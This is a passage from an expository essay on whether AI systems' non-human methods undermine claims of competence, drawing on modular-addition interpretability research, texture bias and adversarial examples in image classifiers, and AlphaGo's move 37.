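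This is a problem for defenders of multiple realizability, because the more varied they say the realizers are, the less reason there is to expect laws that cover them all. Kim thought humans are physically similar enough for there to be laws of human psychology, and that there might be separate laws for Martians, but he doubted that one psychology could cover both.

Fodor answered in 1997 that jade is a bad comparison, because jade is just two minerals that share a name, whereas pain might have a functional nature of its own. We would then have to investigate whether findings about pain extend across different realizers. In a paper of the same year, Ned Block argued that if evolution, learning or design has selected different mechanisms because they produce a certain effect, it is no coincidence that they share that effect. But this gives no reason to expect them to share properties that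 were not selected for.

Block's reply seems right for many tools and organs. The wings of bats and insects have different origins and structures, yet both produce lift, and an engineer can learn something about flight from either. But someone who studied how bats' wings heal would learn very little about insects' wings. Kim's argument therefore seems weaker for the effect that selection favoured, in this case lift, than for any other property.

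### Predicting from a score

A test score is useful because it supports predictions about things the test didn't include, so Kim's argument applies to it. Two imaginary students, Rosa and Tom, each get about 12 of the 20 items right on the mental rotation test, roughly the average in Hegarty's first study. Rosa rotates everything, and gets 6 of the 10 mirror-image items right and 6 of the 10 items with differently shaped wrong answers. Tom can't rotate images at all. He uses the global-shape strategy to get all 10 items with differently shaped wrong answers, and guesses on the mirror-image items. Each item requires picking two of four candidates, which can be done in six ways, so he should get one or two of the mirror-image items right by luck.

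If both students then take a test with 20 mirror-image items, Rosa should score about 12 again, and Tom about 3. On 20 items of the other type, Rosa should still score about 12, while Tom gets all of them right. In a class where half the students are like Rosa and half are like Tom, the average on the mirror-image test would be between 7 and 8, but no student should expect a score close to that.

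In 1978 Colin MacLeod, Earl Hunt and Nancy Mathews asked students to judge whether short sentences, such as one stating that a star is above a plus sign, matched pictures. Most students seemed to put the picture into words and compare it with the sentence. A smaller group seemed to turn the sentence into an image and compare it with the picture. Speed correlated with verbal ability in the larger group and with spatial ability in the smaller one. A psychologist who had studied only the larger group would have chosen the wrong ability to predict the smaller group's speed.

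In a later experiment, the researchers found that almost everyone could use either strategy after training. That makes people less like the two minerals, since jadeite can't turn into nephrite. It also means that a person may use one process when taking the test and another when someone relies on the prediction.

Predictions from human scores usually stay accurate despite these differences because they average over the strategies people use. If nine in ten engineering applicants solve the items as Rosa does, both this year and next, this year's correlation between scores and grades will hold about as well next year, although it will mislead examiners about applicants who solve them as Tom does. The correlation becomes unreliable when the mix of strategies changes, for example because a coaching company starts teaching the global-shape strategy.

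An AI model is a more extreme case, because the record behind the prediction may contain nothing that works like it. Suppose a model scores 18 on the mental rotation test. People with that score tend to do well in engineering courses, but the record covers only people. If the model solves the items by a very different process, the record gives little support for a prediction about how well it will do at engineering. This is a good reason to consider whether a model solves items as people do whenever someone uses a correlation found in people to interpret the model's score, as happens when [people predict work performance from exams].

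However, Kim's argument doesn't show that the prediction is false, or that only a human-like process could make it reliable. Geologists can learn about nephrite by examining samples of it, and researchers can likewise give the model mirror-image items, unfamiliar objects and engineering problems, and build up a record for systems of its type. On the generality view, that would be enough if the tasks covered the construct's range. Block's point about selection also gives some reason to expect that a model trained to answer correctly over a wide range of tasks will keep doing so within that range. It gives much less reason to expect the model's mistakes, or its other abilities, to match those of a person with the same score.

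A human-like process can mislead an examiner too. A model that checked whether the end arms were parallel and otherwise guessed would be using a strategy that people use, and it would make the same mistakes as Tom. The strategy would still be a shortcut if the test is meant to measure "recognising an object from a new angle", because it fails whenever the only alternative is the object's mirror image.

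## A network that adds by turning around a circle

Researchers can study how a small neural network solves a problem more directly than how a person solves a spatial test, because they can inspect every number inside the network. The most closely studied example learned to add by a method that schools don't teach. This network allows a direct test of the generality view, because the task is small enough for researchers to check its answer to every possible question.

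The task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. Clocks use modulus 12. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The possible answers run from 0 to 11, with 0 in place of the clock's 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add with modulus 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56. The network quickly got all its training questions right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others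 rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### The Clock method

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to place numbers on a circle and add their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this the Clock method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

With modulus 12, the numbers sit 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths end to end. On a straight scale, 8 + 6 lands on 14 and someone still has to subtract 12, a step that the full turn around the circle makes unnecessary.

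The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, not as an angle. For a modulus P, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 360° × k/P. The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to the start. To add two angles from their coordinates, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

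sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

In the example, 8 has the coordinates (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 has (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), the coordinates of the point at 60°.

The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and picks the answer with the highest score. For 8 + 6, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, on the far side of the circle, scores −1.

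With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high lands right beside the right answer at frequency 14, but almost opposite it at frequency 35. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the one that is 8 too high gets about 1.4.

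The score formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. A formula can fit well without describing the cause, so the researchers also removed parts of the network's computation. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved the network's performance. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of a method than an examiner can usually get from a person.

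### The Pizza method

The Clock method has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which adjusts how much weight each input gets. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them. These networks still learned to add perfectly, but they seemed to use a different method, which the researchers called Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the rim.

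A Pizza network averages the two points. For 8 + 6 with modulus 12, the average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43). This point lies at 210°, 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2.

Doubling works because the average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, and twice that direction's angle is the sum of the two points' angles. For example, 11 and 1 are at 330° and 30°, which add up to 360°. Half of that is 180°, but the average points to 0°. Doubling either angle gives the same direction, since 0° and 360° are the same direction.

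The network can double an angle without multiplying anything. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and simple artificial neurons can easily compute absolute values. A similar expression gives the sine. In the example, this approximation gives about 63° instead of 60°, which is still closest to the angle for 2. Trained networks use a more complicated version of the same method.

The method has a weakness that the Clock method lacks. The score for an answer c is now

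|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor is the distance of the average from the centre. For 8 and 2, which lie at 240° and 60°, that distance is zero. The average is the centre itself, which has no direction to double. With modulus 12 there are six such opposite pairs, with six different answers, and the method can't tell them apart.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but some are nearly opposite, and extra frequencies handle those pairs. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite at frequency 3, where their average is 0.03 from the centre. At frequency 17 they are close together and their average is 0.93 from the centre, so the network can use that circle to find the answer.

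Modulus 12 needs a different fix, because 8 and 2 are still opposite at every odd frequency, and the right answer, 10, falls on the same point as 4 at every even frequency. Zhong and colleagues found that their networks also form "accompanying" circles, which would solve this problem. An accompanying circle has twice the frequency, so 8 and 2 both land at 120°. The network uses the opposite direction, 300°, which corresponds to 10 on the original circle. For 8 + 8, this second circle points to the wrong answer, but the first circle is then at full strength. If the second circle is weighted half as much as the first, the right answer gets the highest score for every pair.

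The researchers tested how much each circle contributed in a network that adds modulo 59 by keeping some circles and deleting the rest. With one circle, the network was 32.8% accurate. With three, it was more than 90% accurate (they report 91.4% in one place and 99.7% in another), and adding the three accompanying circles raised accuracy to 100%. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each main circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

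Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks clearly arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those methods for later study. An examiner who saw only the networks' perfect scores would have had no reason to suspect this variety.

### When two methods are the same

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, argue that Clock and Pizza networks have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

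The system described earlier, which adds by keeping remainders, relies on the same theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors, so the networks can only approximate this. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the right answer's nearest neighbours are the numbers 8 and 16 places away at frequency 14, and those 35 and 70 places away at frequency 42. Only the right answer is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. With modulus 66, which has smaller factors, the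 networks tended to use frequencies that sort numbers by exact remainders.

In that paper, Clock and Pizza are still different ways of carrying out a shared plan. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge that distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined how groups of neurons in the first layer after attention respond to each pair of numbers. If a network had already added the angles, the responses should lie on the rim of a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as the Pizza method predicts. After training hundreds more networks, the team concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Their finding changes the account of how the network combines two numbers but doesn't undermine the evidence that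 it depends on a few frequencies.

Researchers have also mistaken one method for another because of the tools they used. Networks that multiply with a modulus seemed to need nearly every frequency, which suggested a method quite unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication showed that a network trained with modulus 113 converts multiplication into addition. The same conversion works with modulus 7, where 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12.

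Computer scientists have no general rule for deciding when two programs use the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such rule is possible. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, the modern version divides repeatedly, leaving remainders of 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly, through 30, 12 and 6. The subtracting version is slower, and a child who can't yet divide could use it, but most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm.

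They also describe chains of changes, each too small to produce a new algorithm, that end in a clearly different one. They conclude that whether two programs count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone running a program cares about its speed, while someone using it in a proof cares about the underlying idea.

Later researchers have tried to measure degrees of sameness instead. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with the earlier paper, proposes a distance between programs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare the internal states of two networks without first working out what either is doing. They tried this on a task with known methods, checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their hand-built methods sorted the list and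 two used counting. On a scale where 1 means that two methods are indistinguishable by the test, the sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting methods. Sun and Toneva also argue that asking whether two methods are the same makes sense only at a chosen level of detail.

This makes the human-likeness view hard to apply to the networks that add. Moving a hand around a clock face is a familiar way to work out when a meeting ends, but nobody does it by multiplying cosines, and few people would recognise the Chinese remainder theorem in it. As with mental rotation, whether the networks count as adding the way people do depends on how much detail the judges include when they describe the method.

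Blass and colleagues advise starting from the purpose, and someone who reads a benchmark score mainly wants to know where the system will fail. For that purpose, the pure Clock and Pizza methods differ because only Pizza has trouble with opposite pairs, even though both turn numbers into points on a circle. A person who carries digits, as taught in school, has no special trouble with those pairs, so in this respect Clock is closer to the school method than to Pizza.

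### The argument against mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf think people are mistaken to assume that a language model's solution must lack generality if its strategy differs substantially from the one people use, even when the model does as well as people or better. They call this mistake "mechanistic chauvinism".

They begin their argument by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success on a task under ideal conditions. Many different computations could give a system that capacity, so what matters is how general and flexible its computations are. A computation doesn't become less general by differing from how people do the task.

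Millière and Rathkopf imagine an algorithm that adds in a non-human way. The modular addition networks are a real counterpart to it, although Millière and Rathkopf cite them for a different reason. Nanda and colleagues found that the general method forms while the network's test results are still poor, and that the results jump only once training has removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf take this to show that a competent system can fail because something else in it interferes.

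The case supports their main argument. The network was not trained on about 8,900 of the 12,769 questions, yet it answered nearly all of those correctly, and the removal experiments show that it used its circles to do this. It would have been wrong to infer from its strange method that it would fail on new questions.

A more cautious critic could accept this result and still treat an unfamiliar method as a reason to test further. People have used column addition for centuries and know where it goes wrong. When Zhong and colleagues first found the Pizza method, nobody had a record of its errors, and it turned out to have a weakness that no schoolteacher would think to test for. So an unfamiliar method should be tested more widely, but if it passes, its unfamiliarity doesn't count against it.

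Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the only standard available for judging language models. This may seem right because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and because the models learn from what humans write.

They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they want to use these as a template for the search rather than as conditions that any competent system must meet. They also argue that experiments should decide whether a model has an ability. If the definition of addition included facts about neurons, no silicon computer could add, however it behaved, and no experiment could change that. They therefore want to set physical implementation aside and compare algorithms.

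This reply works well against a definition of an ability that requires brain tissue, but less well against one that requires a particular algorithm. Suppose a teacher defines "column addition" as adding digit by digit and carrying. A silicon computer could satisfy that definition, and researchers could test whether it does. The network that adds on circles would fail, and the teacher would have made no logical mistake. So Millière and Rathkopf still need a separate reason to think that an ability such as addition or reasoning isn't defined by how humans do it. Such a reason is easy to find for addition, since people already credit calculators and abacus users with correct sums, but much harder to find for reasoning.

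Their reply also assumes a clear distinction between an algorithm and its implementation. Zhong and colleagues call Clock and Pizza two algorithms, while McCracken and colleagues call them two implementations of one. If researchers can't agree on that distinction in a network this small, setting implementation aside won't settle many disputes about large models.

### How general a method has to be

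Millière and Rathkopf never say how general a strategy has to be. That matters for Nanda and colleagues' network because it can add with only one modulus, 113. Its input symbols for numbers run from 0 to 112, and it has no way to receive the number 113 or an instruction to use modulus 59. To add with another modulus, it would need new symbols and new training.

The Clock method works for any modulus, because a mathematician can choose new angles and use the same identities. The network can't do this, because it has learned one set of coordinates for each of its 113 numbers and has no procedure for producing others. A system can therefore use a general method without being general itself, so predictions of what it will do should be based on the range of problems it can handle, not the range its method covers.

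Even that range doesn't distinguish the network from a lookup table. A table with 12,769 entries would answer every question the network can receive, so Millière and Rathkopf's objection that tables can't deal with new cases doesn't apply. An examiner can rule out memorisation of twenty-digit sums because the table would be too large, but that reasoning fails here. The network has more than 200,000 adjustable numbers, far more than the table has entries, and it did memorise its questions early in training.

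Unlike a lookup table, the network worked out most of its answers from a sample. A table filled in from the same 30% of questions would be blank for the other 70%. The network also looks up only the coordinates of the 113 individual numbers and computes everything else. This difference matters if competence includes how a system gets from what it has learned to new answers, but not to someone who only needs sums with modulus 113.

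The network can add with modulus 113, but it can't do modular addition in general or ordinary addition. For example, it gives 17 for 60 + 70. This limit doesn't come from the network's being unlike a person. A child who could work out on a clock when a meeting ends, but didn't know what 10 + 3 makes, would have the same kind of limited skill while using a human method.

An examiner could easily miss the limit. In 6,441 of the 12,769 questions, slightly more than half, the sum is 112 or less, so modular addition gives the same answer as ordinary addition. On a test of only those questions, the network could score 100% and appear to have learned ordinary addition. Its method would be an unfamiliar general strategy if the test were meant to measure addition with modulus 113, but a shortcut if it were meant to measure ordinary addition.

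## Image features that predict well but that people do not use

Researchers could check the modular addition network's answer to every possible question, but they cannot do the same for an image classifier, a program that labels pictures with words such as "cat" or "truck", because there are too many possible pictures. Instead, they usually test it on thousands of photographs that were not in its training data. By the late 2010s, some neural networks matched people on such benchmarks. Experiments then showed that the networks did so partly by using information that people ignore or cannot see.

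### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and neural networks relied on an object's shape or its surface texture to recognise it. The study compared people with four convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The test included pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

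The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then made 1,280 new pictures using style transfer, which gives one picture the fine surface patterns of another while leaving its outlines roughly in place. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it was.

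Among the answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and it labelled the cat an Indian elephant. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Texture predicts ImageNet's labels well. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an animal's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. When the researchers repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and retrained that network, the figure fell to 10%. A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test. It also handled almost every kind of distortion except blurring better than a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. The same design can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending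 on its training pictures.

### What later tests found

The conflict test probably exaggerated the difference between people and networks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the style transfer covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture more space than the shape. The texture also came with colours and fragments of outline. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

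The background affects shape scores a good deal. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test with no texture behind the object. Removing the texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised them on the original test.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They destroyed local shape by cutting pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, smoothed away texture, or removed colour. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each classifier kept.

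| Classifier | Pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended much more on small pieces of shape than on texture. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to the twenty human participants in the features it relied on, though it could still make mistakes on different pictures than they did. In the same study, networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, which is reasonable when the task is to tell a field from a housing estate.

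Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to how the original test is scored. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a new test from pictures meant to carry one clear cue each. ResNet-50 showed almost no preference on it, while two newer model families, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favoured shape. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to use both cues better.

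The claim that networks recognise objects by texture and people recognise them by shape is out of date for newer models and was too simple for older ones. A network that relies on texture is using a shortcut if "recognising cats" includes recognising a cat in a painting, but texture may work well for sorting ordinary photographs.

### Useful features and robust ones

Besides texture, which people can see, networks respond to patterns that people can't see. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody could tell, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. A common explanation was that the networks had learned random quirks of their training pictures.

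Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations work by changing patterns that really do predict the right label. They define a feature as any rule f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale the numbers so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 for one (say, cats) and −1 for the other (dogs). A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

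E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over all pictures of the kind in question. The average is positive when f tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still passes after an opponent has altered every picture in the most damaging way allowed:

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is an alteration, and "inf" takes the lowest value that any alteration in a permitted set Δ can produce.

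Suppose the shape of the ears scores 0.5 on the first formula, and no permitted alteration can lower that by more than 0.1. It still scores at least 0.4 on the second, so it is robustly useful. A faint pattern in the fur scores 0.6, but a permitted alteration can lower that to −0.4, so that the pattern points to the wrong animal. The pattern is still the better guide on unaltered photographs. Ordinary training rewards a network only for getting those photographs right, so it does not favor using the ears.

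Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 95.25% of new photographs correctly, but none once the researchers had altered each one within their limit. A network trained on altered photographs classified 70.90% of the new altered ones correctly, but its accuracy on unaltered ones was lower, at 90.83%. Researchers still disagree about whether vision transformers, a newer design, are less vulnerable, and *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) cites work on both sides.

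### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether the fragile patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and picked another class, such as "frog". They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a frog, then labelled it "frog", although a person would still clearly see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network only on the altered images, and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels.

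In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each image's new label at random. In the other, they replaced each class with the next one on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet animals |
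|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, although its figures are the lowest. A network that had learned from what people see in those pictures would call every normal dog a frog and get almost everything wrong. The network in that row got 43.7% right, so it must have learned what frogs look like from alterations to pictures of dogs that people can't see.

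The version with random labels is weaker evidence because, as *Robust Feature Leakage* explains, the small alterations can also carry faint traces of robust features. In the other version, the robust features point to the wrong answer, so such traces can't explain the result. Another critic, Eric Wallace, objected that the alterations came from a network trained on correct labels and had passed its knowledge to the new network. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only fragile features could have carried that knowledge.

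Some adversarial examples have a different cause. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made alterations that fool one network but not others, and that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls this one "adversarial bugs". The experiments therefore establish that fragile but informative patterns exist, but not how many of a network's failures come from them.

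Like the network that adds on circles, a network that uses these patterns isn't guessing or recalling stored answers, since the test photographs were new to it. But a change too small for anyone to notice can make the patterns in a photograph indicate the wrong answer, and a correct method of addition doesn't have this weakness.

### Whether the network is mistaken

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people have been too quick to call the network's answers errors. If a pattern reliably predicts what it should, he thinks it is anthropocentric to reject it because people can't perceive it. We don't fault Einstein for seeing things in equations that others missed.

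Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives the example of birds that have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three. These birds may see striking and real contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to us. He also speculates that AlphaFold outperformed earlier methods at predicting how proteins fold because it used complex patterns spread along the whole protein, similar to those that make image classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples.

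Buckner accepts that some predictive patterns may be artefacts, which come from the way an instrument interacts with what it records, rather than real features of the world. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is good evidence of where the light was, but it isn't an object in the scene. To tell artefacts from real features, Buckner recommends checking whether very different methods find the same pattern. The fragile features pass a weak version of this check, because adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in networks of other designs. However, those designs have a lot in common, so they could share an artefact.

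One reply to Buckner is that object recognition just means giving objects the labels people give them. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) builds this into its definition of an adversarial example, where the correct label is the one a person would give. On that definition, the altered panda is a panda, and "gibbon" is wrong even if the pattern behind it is real.

But people make mistakes too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that altered pictures can mislead people who see them only briefly, and points out that people could not, by definition, be misled if human judgement set the right answer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) treats human labels as perhaps the best available approximation to the truth, and expresses hope for machines that are harder to fool than people are.

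Buckner answers that artificially made pictures usually have no true label, so nothing settles whether the person or the machine is right. That seems correct for pictures generated from scratch, which look like nonsense at first sight. Even on these, people and machines may differ less than it appears, since Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often pick out the label a machine had given. Buckner's answer is much less convincing for the altered panda. The original photograph was of a panda, and changing the pixels afterwards doesn't change which animal it was, so we can say the network is wrong without appealing to human perception.

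His case is stronger for protein folding. Scientists can measure a protein's shape in the laboratory, so they can check a prediction without asking whether a person would have made it. A pattern that people can't grasp is as trustworthy as its record of predictions, at least for proteins like those already tested. With photographs, the network may have learned something true about what pictures of gibbons usually contain and still misclassify this one.

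*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that a system misclassifies an altered stop sign only if it was a stop-sign detector to begin with. The alteration may instead reveal that the system was tracking another property that stop signs normally have. On this account, a score of 95% on normal photographs is still good evidence that a network can sort normal photographs, but weaker evidence that it detects the things its labels name.

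### Who chooses the permitted changes

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on Δ, the set of alterations that people choose to permit. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues permitted any alteration for which the square root of the summed squared changes to the colour values was at most 0.5. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An alteration spread evenly over the picture can therefore change each value by up to about 0.009, less than 1% of the range.

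This limit is only a rough stand-in for "too small to matter". Brightening the whole picture by 5% of the range is a change of about 2.8, more than five times the limit, yet people would still easily recognise the panda. A network could resist every permitted change and still fail on the brightened picture. If Δ included repainting an object with another animal's skin, texture would no longer be robust, but shape still would be. A list of permitted changes based on the vision of birds with four types of colour cell would presumably exclude some changes to plumage that people would never notice.

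Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) goes further and suggests that researchers want classifiers to be unstable in exactly the way human vision is, though they rarely say so. We treat a machine's odd errors as failures at the task, while we accept optical illusions as a natural feature of our eyesight.

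This complicates the generality view, because for object recognition people usually set the construct's range by asking which changes to a picture make no difference to them. The choice of test pictures then depends on a human standard, even if nobody requires a human process. But the standard need not come from human eyesight. A car's stop-sign detector has to cope with stickers because someone may put them on a sign, and it would have to even if people found stickered signs hard to read.

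## Game strategies that people later learned from machines

People usually decide which label a photograph should have, but the rules of Go determine who wins, so a move can look wrong to every expert and still turn out to be good. The best-known example is move 37 of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016.

### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, four games to one.

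On move 37, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, putting a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players often use a shoulder hit against a stone on the third line, but against one on the fourth it seemed too generous, because it lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory along the side. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and he lost the game.

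AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks. According to Google DeepMind, one network selected moves and the other predicted the winner. The engineers first trained the system on thousands of games between experts and then had it play against versions of itself. Its training on expert games allowed it to estimate how likely a human was to play a given move, which for move 37 was about 1 in 10,000.

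That low figure counted against the move during the search. At each step, AlphaGo examined the move with the highest total of

V + c × P/(1 + N)

where V is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability that a human would play it, N is the number of times the search has already examined it, and c is the same for every move in the position. A move that people play 30% of the time starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large as move 37's. If the search hasn't yet looked at move 37, the two bonuses become equal only after it has examined the popular move 2,999 times. katbailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome this.

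Winning one game doesn't prove that a particular move was good, since AlphaGo might have won in spite of it. Players now judge a move by comparing a strong program's estimate of the winning chances after that move with its estimates for the alternatives. They trust these estimates because programs that rely on them have beaten the best professionals. Nine years after the match, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) called move 37 "exceptionally strong".

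### Why a strange move can count as skill

Skill at Go or chess is defined by outcomes, because the rules reward only the final result and leave players free to choose any legal move. The fact that people don't use a winning strategy is therefore no objection to it.

Tournaments forbid players to get help. In Block's example, Jones plays two grandmasters and copies each one's moves into his game against the other, so he plays brilliantly without any skill at chess. His method is a problem because the skill belongs to the grandmasters, whereas AlphaGo chose its own moves.

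Lee Sedol said that move 37 convinced him AlphaGo was creative, while one of its engineers called it "really a very, very simple program". If creativity depends partly on how someone arrives at an idea, we can't tell from the match result which of them was right.

Even a claim that a move is good should specify which opponents it is good against. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, so it looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes. People play against opponents who get tired and make mistakes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that a person in a drawn position may choose a slightly worse move because it makes the game more confusing.

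### How professional Go changed

Lee later said that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Strong Go programs became freely available in 2017, and professionals began to study with them.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, one of these programs, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. In each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The professional's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if the estimates were 55% for KataGo's move and 52% for the professional's, the professional scored 97.

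The researchers looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where people seem to learn most from AI. After adjusting for differences between players, they found that the quality of moves barely changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

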